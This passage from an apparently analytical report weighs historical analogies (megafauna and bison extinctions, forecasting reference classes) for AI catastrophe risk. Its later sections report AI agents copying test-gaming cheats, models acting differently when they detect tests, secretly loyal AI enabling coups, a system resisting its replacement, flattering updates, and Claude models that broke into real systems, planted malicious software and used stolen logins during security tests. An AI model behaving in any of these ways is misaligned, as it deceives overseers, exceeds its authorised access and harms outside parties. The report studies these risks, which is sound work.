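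Counting papers is a poor way to weigh evidence, since a study of one Siberian species counts as much as a global analysis. The geographical breakdown in *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* is more informative. Climate is the dominant explanation for Eurasia and the Arctic, but the overwhelming majority of global studies and almost all studies of islands attribute the extinctions to people.

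New Zealand is the clearest case. Polynesians settled it around 1300, long after the ice age, and its giant flightless birds, the moa, were gone within about two centuries. Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014) estimated that only a few thousand people lived there at the time. On the continents, many of the lost species would probably have survived without people, but nobody knows how many.

### Why predators usually spare their prey

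Wolves have hunted deer for a very long time without exterminating them. When deer become scarce, wolves starve or have fewer pups, so the deer recover even though the wolves show no restraint. Prey also evolve better defences as predators evolve better attacks.

A standard model shows why this protection can fail. If N is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the prey population changes at the rate

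dN/dt = rN − aNP

where r is how fast the prey can multiply and a is the share of the prey that one predator kills each year. The prey decline whenever aP is greater than r. For a predator that eats nothing else, P soon falls too, and the killing slows. But people also ate plants, fish and small game, so their numbers could hold steady while the mammoths disappeared.

Suppose a herd of a million giant herbivores can grow by 3 percent a year, but 4,000 hunters each kill one in every 100,000 of the animals a year, or 4 percent in total. The herd shrinks by 1 percent a year. Hunters would see it fall by about a fifth over a 25-year generation, and it would be down to its last animal after about 1,400 years. None of them wants the extinction or needs to know that it is happening. Once only 10,000 animals remained, each hunter would kill just one every ten years, so the animal would hardly matter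 as food, yet the herd would keep shrinking. The same rate of hunting would barely affect rabbits, which can double their numbers in a year.

People could also improve a spear or a hunting method within a generation, much faster than a mammoth could evolve a defence. Both features might apply to AI. A system that didn't depend on people would have no reason to stop when people became scarce, and it might improve faster than they could adapt.

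The model doesn't imply that a more capable species always drives out its neighbours. The ecological principle that two species competing for exactly the same resources can't coexist seems to have little empirical support, as Zach Freitas-Groff points out in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He has tried to estimate how often the arrival of a capable species leads to extinctions.

### From two-thirds to half a percent

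Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* had also used species extinctions as a reference class, alongside a list of human disasters. Freitas-Groff asks, more narrowly, what share of species die out after a much more intelligent one appears among them. He uses the answer as a starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction.

His estimates range from 0 to 67 percent, the highest being the share of large-animal genera that disappeared after people arrived. But he thinks considering humans alone would be misleading, because other apes and monkeys are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, none has caused an extinction. So he also divides the human figures by the number of great apes (8 species or 4 genera) or primates (450 species or 72 genera), counting genera where the figure is for genera.

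| What people caused or may cause | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of large-animal genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Loss of large-animal species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Loss of large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% | 0.08% |
| Projected loss of all mammal species within 100 years | 15.9% | 1.99% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff also includes invasive mammals, because they bring new abilities to a place even if they aren't especially clever. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

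He then has to decide how fast an AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would cause no extinctions in its first fifty years, because people took thousands of years to cause theirs. If its pace depended on how much computing it did, it could do everything people did to large animals within fifty years. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

For the first fifty years, Freitas-Groff's summary gives a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 percent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 percent, about a thirteenth as much. A later part of the same document gives 8.24 and 0.907 percent, and he describes the work as rough. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so the largest ones dominate. His geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so one tiny estimate can lower the result sharply.

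For large-animal species, the arithmetic mean of the three estimates (50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent) is 18.8 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 4.0 percent. Adding a fourth estimate of zero lowers the arithmetic mean to 14.1 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate, which lowers the geometric result to 1.7 percent.

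The arithmetic mean seems the better choice because the estimates differ mainly in which comparison they use. If someone thinks there is a one-in-three chance that humans alone are the proper comparison, and that the 50 percent figure would then apply, they can't consistently put the overall risk below 16.7 percent.

The division by 8 or 450 is also questionable because it treats gorillas as a species that could have done what humans did but didn't. Carlsmith has observed that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He meant this as an objection to the second-species argument, since it shows that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. But it could equally mean that control requires abilities that only humans have, such as building on one another's inventions. In that case the other primates provide almost no evidence, and the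 sample contains only one species.

Another problem with turning a share of species into a probability for humanity is that the 50 and 67 percent figures cover only large animals, which suffered most. Humans are heavy enough to count as megafauna, and they breed slowly. But there are 8 billion of them, they live on every continent, and they can eat almost anything. In these respects they are more like rats than mammoths. If an AI harmed people in some way other than hunting them, body size might not matter. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting and disease are only two of the ways a species can expand without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same by other means.

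*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is more sceptical of such comparisons. It cites animal extinction as one of those people have had to resort to because extinction by AI is so unlike the political events that forecasters usually predict.

Humans have also harmed species without driving them extinct. People now use about half of the world's habitable land, and the wildlife populations that researchers monitor have shrunk by an average of 69 percent since 1970, although most of those species still exist. Russell's gorillas, for example, survive, but people decide how much forest they keep.

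### Who killed the bison?

Nobody recorded how the mammoths died, but the near-extinction of the North American bison is well documented. The economist M. Scott Taylor describes it in *Buffalo Hunt* (2011). About 10 to 15 million bison still lived on the Great Plains around 1870. Hunters killed almost all of them in just over ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 remained in the wild.

Before 1870, traders mostly wanted bison skins for winter robes, which took a lot of work to prepare and required thick fur. Then tanners in Europe learned to make bison hides into tough leather for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines. Hides could now be sold year-round, and new railways could carry them east.

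Taylor argues that bison hunting stayed profitable because bison leather competed with cattle leather on a huge world market, where even millions of extra hides had little effect on the price. Normally, so many hides would have lowered the price until hunting was no longer profitable.

Nobody owned the bison herds, so, as with overfishing, no hunter gained by holding back. Suppose a hide sold for $3, and a cow left alive would produce calves worth $6 in hides a few years later. An owner might well wait. But with 1,000 hunters on the plains, each equally likely to shoot the calves, a hunter who spared the cow could expect only $6/1,000, or less than a cent. Even a hunter who hoped bison would survive would do better to shoot.

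Some powerful people did welcome the slaughter, because the Plains nations depended on bison for food and the government wanted to force them onto reservations. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in 1873 that he would not seriously regret the animal's disappearance. The next year Congress passed a bill to protect bison, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse unsigned. A different president might have saved some of the herds, if the army had enforced the law across such a large area. But the hunters had enough reason to kill bison without encouragement from the government.

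The cause therefore depends on whether we treat humanity as a single agent. If we do, as in the gorilla problem, the bison died because a far more capable agent wanted their hides, and they would have lived without humans. But humanity never collectively decided anything about bison. The cause was mainly structural, because removing any one hunter would have changed almost nothing, whereas secure ownership or an enforceable limit on hunting could have saved millions of animals.

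An AI catastrophe could also fit both descriptions. In the worse outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, AI-run businesses outbid people for necessities. People would be facing agents they couldn't resist, and competition among those agents would explain why none of them held back. People who fear misaligned AI and people who fear runaway competition can therefore both fairly cite the bison.

They would draw different lessons about prevention, though. Making each AI system care a little about people might not be enough, just as a hunter's mild fondness for bison wasn't. Rules that the systems wrote for themselves might not be enough either. A few ranchers saved bison by fencing in small herds. Ownership ended the race to shoot the animals but let owners decide their future, and most of the several hundred thousand bison alive today are raised for meat.

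### Design, inspection and bargaining

Freitas-Groff says his species estimates might be too high because people choose how to train AI systems and can decide not to release them, whereas gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would want. But he also thinks absolute intelligence could matter as well as the gap between two species, especially if AI systems can improve themselves, and he leans slightly towards the estimates being too low. How much it helps that people design AI systems depends on Ngo's third claim. If developers can't reliably control which goals their training produces, they are better off than the gorillas' ancestors were, but perhaps not by much.

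Mammoths couldn't study human hunters before meeting them, and moa on one side of New Zealand learned nothing from the deaths of moa on the other. People can test an AI system in advance, examine its internal workings, watch what it does, and share a warning around the world within hours. These advantages would shrink if a system could detect tests and behaved well only during them.

Large animals also couldn't negotiate. Goldstein's analysis of war between humans and AI systems assumes that the two sides could make offers, even if neither could trust the other to keep a promise. Neanderthals may be a closer precedent than mammoths, because they made tools and may have had some form of language. They disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Researchers disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed.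 Some Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, so their disappearance wasn't simply an extermination.

Being able to talk helps only if each side has something the other can't take. Hunters could get everything they wanted from a mammoth by killing it. AI systems still depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. Until machines can do that work themselves, people have a bargaining position that mammoths lacked.

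## Does the historical record apply to AI?

The argument from history puts AI catastrophes in the same reference class as past wars, famines and epidemics. But AI also fits several other classes, which have very different records of disaster. It is an invention, it can serve as a weapon, and it may come to control resources as states and companies do. Some people also class it with newly capable species, comparing it to the hunters who met the mammoths.

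### One technology, many reference classes

Freitas-Groff tried most of these classes, not just species. His estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he combines the numbers.

| AI classed with | Average chance of extinction within 50 years | A reason to doubt the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | An asteroid has no goals |
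| AI systems so far | 0.07% | Small incidents have to stand in for 8 billion deaths |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong aims |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | Someone has to decide which inventions seemed threatening |
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |

Weapons are among the known extinction threats. If deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a wartime attack has about a 1 in 11,500 chance of killing 8 billion people. This estimate extrapolates far beyond anything on record, which is as risky here as it was for wars and plagues.

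The estimate for inventions depends heavily on definitions. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff has to estimate a rate from zero cases, and he uses 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction. Counting seven broad kinds of threatening invention gives 0.5/8, or 6.3 percent, while counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent. Those figures are close to the ends of his range for this class, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how finely one divides the same history.

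He also considers governments and companies, because they combine many minds and so can do things no individual could. He gets no extinction estimate from this class, but he estimates that such organisations control about 20 percent of resources on average. Across all his classes, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent, so by his figures a loss of control looks much more likely than extinction.

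None of these estimates divides the risk between structural and agential causes, but the choice of reference class nearly decides that question in advance. Classing AI with species treats it as a capable agent, while classing it with companies treats it as an organisation under pressure from its rivals. An invention could do harm in either way. Steinhardt's list of human catastrophes is no more neutral, because humans were the most capable participants in every event on it.

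### Why start with past cases?

Forecasters take the outside view when they ask how often similar things happened before, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case. The outside view has a good record on ordinary tasks. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, which is when they said they usually finished.

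Freitas-Groff cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that an estimate based on similar past cases (the outside view) is much more likely to be realistic than one based on the details of the case at hand, if people apply both methods with equal skill. He adds that most people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero, so a past frequency can at least put them in the right range. Past cases can also test a theory. For example, some arguments about AI assume that any intelligent being tends to seek resources and protect itself, which implies that intelligent animals should do so too.

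A 2022 forecasting tournament gives the outside view mixed support. It brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that extended the current trend or a rule that assumed no change on the 38 questions that now have answers.

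AI was an exception to the generally slow pace of change. In July 2025, it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. Expecting little to change therefore produced good forecasts on most questions but poor ones on AI. People's accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

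### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, accepts the shopping and essay experiments but complains that people cite them to stop an argument about something quite different. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he compares the student's essays to balls drawn from one barrel. The earlier essays resemble one another about as much as they resemble the next one, and the same causes probably produced them all. A machine that improves itself doesn't resemble any past event that closely.

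Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes over what to compare AI with. One commenter grouped belief in advanced AI with prophecies of a new world, and claimed that none had ever come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He predicted from this pattern that the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could have responded by comparing AI to the origin of life. He suspected that people choose the comparison that supports what they already believe, and he preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

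Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to end the discussion and had written far more about AI than that one projection. He thought outside and inside views differed in degree, with outside views relying on surface features that people know to be useful and inside views relying on longer chains of inference about hidden features. So he wanted to ask how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked in earlier predictions.

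The two had already had a version of this argument on a mailing list. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested that even an unprecedented event has a reference class, past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, and that one could count how many came true. A reply in the same thread objected that if the class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. Hanson's count would at least check overconfidence, but it would mix religious prophecies with forecasts of nuclear energy, and its result would depend on which predictions people remembered to include.

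Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them all shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his analysis, the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, the greater the worry.

Examining why people disagree about AI risk is useful, but it doesn't make them agree. In the spring of 2023, eleven AI risk sceptics and eleven people worried about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world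 usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Learning the answer to the best question they found that could be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI will do severe damage to humanity within a thousand years, with median estimates of 30 and 40 percent, so much of their dispute was about how soon such damage might happen.

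### A share that depends on a new number

Suppose that structural causes carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe over the next 25 years, and that AI adds a new agential risk from rogue systems or from individuals with much greater power. If we treat the two as separate and simply add them, the structural share is

structural risk / (structural risk + new agential risk)

If the structural risk is 5 percent and the new risk is 0.5 percent, the structural share of the total is 5/5.5, or about 91 percent. If the new risk is 10 percent, the share is 5/15, or 33 percent. The claim that most risk is structural is false if the new risk is above 5 percent. The historical record provides some evidence about the structural risk, but even knowing the cause of every death in past wars and famines would hardly help determine whether the new risk is 0.5 or 10 percent.

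These figures are plausible. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt estimates a 5 percent chance that an event will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then adds 10 percentage points for AI. His base rate includes epidemics as well as wars and famines, so calling all of it structural is generous.

The added 10 points are his personal judgment, based on AI's similarity to pathogens and conquering groups. He thinks AI might surpass the conquerors, because humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, whereas AI systems might learn to coordinate in groups of any size. His counterarguments are that earlier technologies have a clean record, that AI could help prevent famine, and that the wealth it creates could calm politics. He gives these less weight because they apply to many technologies, while almost no technology can copy itself, adapt and coordinate.

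Steinhardt's follow-up essay, *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, explains how such a system might go wrong. Developers train AI on data instead of building it piece by piece, so it can acquire what he calls unwanted drives, which are persistent patterns of behaviour that nobody designed. In one simulation, an AI whose task was to maximise the speed of highway traffic blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway went faster while the others were stuck. He also worries about misuse, and expects some of the largest risks to come from misuse and unwanted drives together. He thinks people can probably prevent misalignment if they work hard enough, so more of the danger comes from people who don't make that effort.

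It would be wrong to call all 10 of his added points agential, since a company might be careless because a rival is close behind. If half of those points were structural, the structural share of the 15 percent would be 67 percent (10/15) instead of 33 percent (5/15).

Most of the 5 percent in this sum is the ordinary risk of another great plague or war, which would exist even if nobody had ever built an AI. It belongs in an estimate of what could kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, but not in an estimate of what would cause an AI catastrophe, which is what the argument from history is about. Removing it leaves only the 10 added points, which don't come from the historical record. The structural share is then 50 percent if half of those points are structural, and it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent if we don't know how to divide them.

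### Cheating among AI agents

A historical mechanism is easier to apply to AI than a historical percentage, because people can check whether the mechanism is present. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses history in this way for thirteen feared AI failures. Researchers and reporters can already look for the old patterns among AI systems that work together and among the companies that build them.

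In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

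| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, though they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even when working alone. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

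He also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, against 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 percent. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had official approval. In a separate experiment with teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent after the same warning when it was labelled as accepted.

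This resembles the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward. In both cases, a faulty check rewarded a false result, others saw it succeed, and the falsehood spread without anyone asking for it. The resemblance is imperfect because Chinese officials wanted promotion and feared punishment, while the agents weren't competing for anything. Vaid suggests that the label worked as a kind of permission, and that the record also supplied a method to copy.

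The same model behaved very differently in different settings, so the setting was clearly a cause. In one experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. But the model was a cause too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Either keeping the accepted cheat out of the record or using Claude instead would have prevented more than half of the cheating, much as either preventing the crisis or replacing the fanatical leader would have saved most of the victims in the earlier example. So even in a controlled experiment, whether the cause was mainly structural depends on what we choose to hold fixed.

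The cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 percent versus 32 percent). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every task was a small programming exercise, so the results fall far short of showing that AI agents would cause a disaster. They still make it hard to argue that institutional failures happen only in human institutions.

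### Pressure on developers

The evidence about AI companies is less clear, because nobody can rerun the industry under different conditions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed the pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

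OpenAI also revised its policy on severe risks that month. Under the new version, the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This is close to the fisherman's reasoning, although the conditions make the policy milder than a promise to match whatever a rival does.

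In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic kept other commitments, such as publishing regular reports on risk.

This is the clearest case, because the company named its rivals as a reason. But a company that wanted to move faster for profit or prestige would also blame its rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Rules that bound every company equally would provide a better test. If companies then accepted limits they had refused to accept alone, competition had probably been what stopped them. If they lobbied to weaken the rules, their own aims would look more important.

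Customers can push a company in the same direction as its rivals do. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. By its own account, some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but early users liked the new version, and OpenAI went ahead. It withdrew the update within days, after complaints. The incentive to please users was real, but OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because it was visible and did little lasting damage.

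Governments are competing over AI as well. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A state that expects a rival to gain a lasting lead from AI is in much the same position as the declining state in Fearon's model, whoever governs it.

All this makes it very likely that competition affects how carefully companies develop AI, but that is far from enough to support Krueger's claim that most of the existential risk is structural. A company could cut its testing from months to days and still release a harmless model, and a company with no rivals could release a dangerous one by mistake.

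### From a mechanism to a proportion

The old proportion of causes would hold only if AI changed every kind of risk by the same factor. Suppose structural causes accounted for 80 percent of past catastrophic risk and agential ones for 20 percent. If AI doubled both, the structural share would still be 80 percent. If it doubled structural risk and multiplied agential risk by ten, the structural share would fall to 160/360, or about 44 percent. The old mechanisms operate more strongly than before in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by finding them at work among AI companies.

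The historical record is harder to apply to lone agents, because they caused none of the deaths in it, and scaling up a share of zero still gives zero. Applying the historical proportions to AI therefore assumes that AI won't create a new kind of cause, which is the point in dispute.

The historical record leaves out many possible causes of an AI catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, meant to kill: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, AI itself, or no one. It gives no probabilities.

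Critch and Tsimerman's categories don't match the division between structures and agents. In their example of killing by states, governments program fleets of drones to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a fixed line. One violation sets off another until the drones have fought a world war. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional because leaders meant the drones to kill someone. Yet the example closely resembles the structural account of July 1914, in which railway timetables played the role that the drones play here.

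History includes many unintended disasters and much killing by states and companies, so it can inform estimates for three of the five categories. It includes no case in which one person or a few people killed a noticeable share of humanity without help from many others, and none in which a machine tried to. Estimates for the other two categories have to come from evidence about what AI systems can do, what they try to do, and how much help they would need.

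## Where would a superhuman agent break the pattern?

Five limits have held back people who tried to seize power or kill on a large scale. They needed other people's cooperation, relied on scarce expertise, had only one body in one place, grew old and died, and usually faced rivals of similar strength. A superhuman agent might escape all five. Such an agent is an AI system that pursues goals and outperforms the best humans at nearly all the tasks that gaining power requires. No known system meets that definition yet, so the evidence comes from weaker systems and from arguments about what stronger ones could do.

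### Helpers who never refuse

Kevin Kelly's claim that a lone villain can't kill on a large scale depends on the villain needing help from people, who may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the helpers were machines. It concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking, and that can control robots.

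A leader with such systems could replace soldiers, officials and workers with machines that obey one person. Ceaușescu fled on the day his army changed sides, but robot soldiers trained to obey him would have kept firing. Strikes would be less effective, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive could tell a company's AI researchers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Robots that had passed every security test might then turn on the government that bought them. The executive wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

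A coup of this kind would make one person a lone agent. It depends on systems that do exactly what that person wants, so it wouldn't require misaligned AI. Better methods of controlling AI could therefore make such a coup easier, unless developers also limit whom the systems obey.

People could still refuse at an earlier stage, because someone has to approve, buy and deploy the machines. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and check those systems for hidden loyalties. A powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards, but doing so would take time and could alert opponents.

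An AI acting for itself would start without an army and might need people for longer. It could pay or deceive them, and they wouldn't have to share its aims, just as Cortés's allies didn't have to share his. But killing its helpers would endanger the AI while it still depended on people for electricity and chips.

### Knowledge without hands

Expertise used to take years of training, and experts could decline to help. An AI company can copy a trained system in minutes, so one system with expert skills could become thousands. The remaining question is how much today's systems can do.

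METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two years.

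The models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, though. METR rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

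Work inside companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI themselves. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. With task lengths doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

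The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Physical skill may be harder to supply than knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off.

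Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), but that difference could be chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

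Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Still, the trial is good evidence that models with strong scores on biology tests didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. A superhuman agent would have the knowledge, but it would still need a person who could follow its instructions or robots it could control. This gives people some protection while capable robots are rare.

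### A mind in many places

One well-timed bomb could have killed Hitler in 1939, but destroying one data centre would not stop an AI with copies in many others. Forethought calculates that an AI company could run up to 10 billion copies by 2030, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Since the copies could work day and night, they would do the work of about 50 billion people. They would also start out with the same aims, whereas an ambitious person has to persuade followers.

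However, a copy, even a stolen one, can't run without suitable hardware. The most capable systems need specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, and their owners can switch them off. Copies also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. These protections would weaken if systems came to need less computing power, or if owners came to depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

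Death also limits what a tyrant can do, as it did with Stalin and Mao. An AI doesn't age, and a human dictator could set up AI systems to keep pursuing his goals long after his death.

Replacement may limit an AI system in some of the ways that mortality limits people. AI companies release new models every few months and retire old ones. A system that wanted its aims to last would have to prevent its own replacement or make sure that its successor shared those aims. In the second case, it would face much the same alignment problem as its developers. The threat of replacement could also push it to act before it was strong enough to win, which would give people a better chance of stopping it.

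### When a lead keeps growing

Napoleon and Hitler both lost to coalitions. Leading AI companies are close rivals today, so a system that tried to seize power would face others almost as capable. At the rate METR finds task length doubling, a company six months behind has models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. The leader's advantage is useful, but hardly enough to defeat everyone else.

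The gap could widen once AI does much of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data from one of the leading companies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

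Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B when AI doubles A's research speed. B takes six months to reach A's old position and then gets the same boost. By then, A has done research that would have taken a year at the old pace. B is still six months behind, but the amount of research separating them has doubled. If AI eventually made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

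Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Naam's figures are a reason to expect this later. A rival could catch up by stealing the leader's models or hiring its staff, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader down. But rivals that are evenly matched today might not be after a year of automated research.

### What the break-ins showed about aims

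Capability is much less dangerous in a system with no harmful aims. Some of the best recent evidence about aims comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target machine and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

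The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to open an account, looked for money to buy one, and then found a workaround. It uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used login details from one of those systems to reach a real security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had trusted these statements too much. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped after identifying its targets as real, but it continued in most replays.

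Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in a way that justified carrying on, and they recklessly pursued the task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between AI agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

These models were therefore not plotting against anyone, but a system can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and a far more capable system with a larger task could have reason to take far more.

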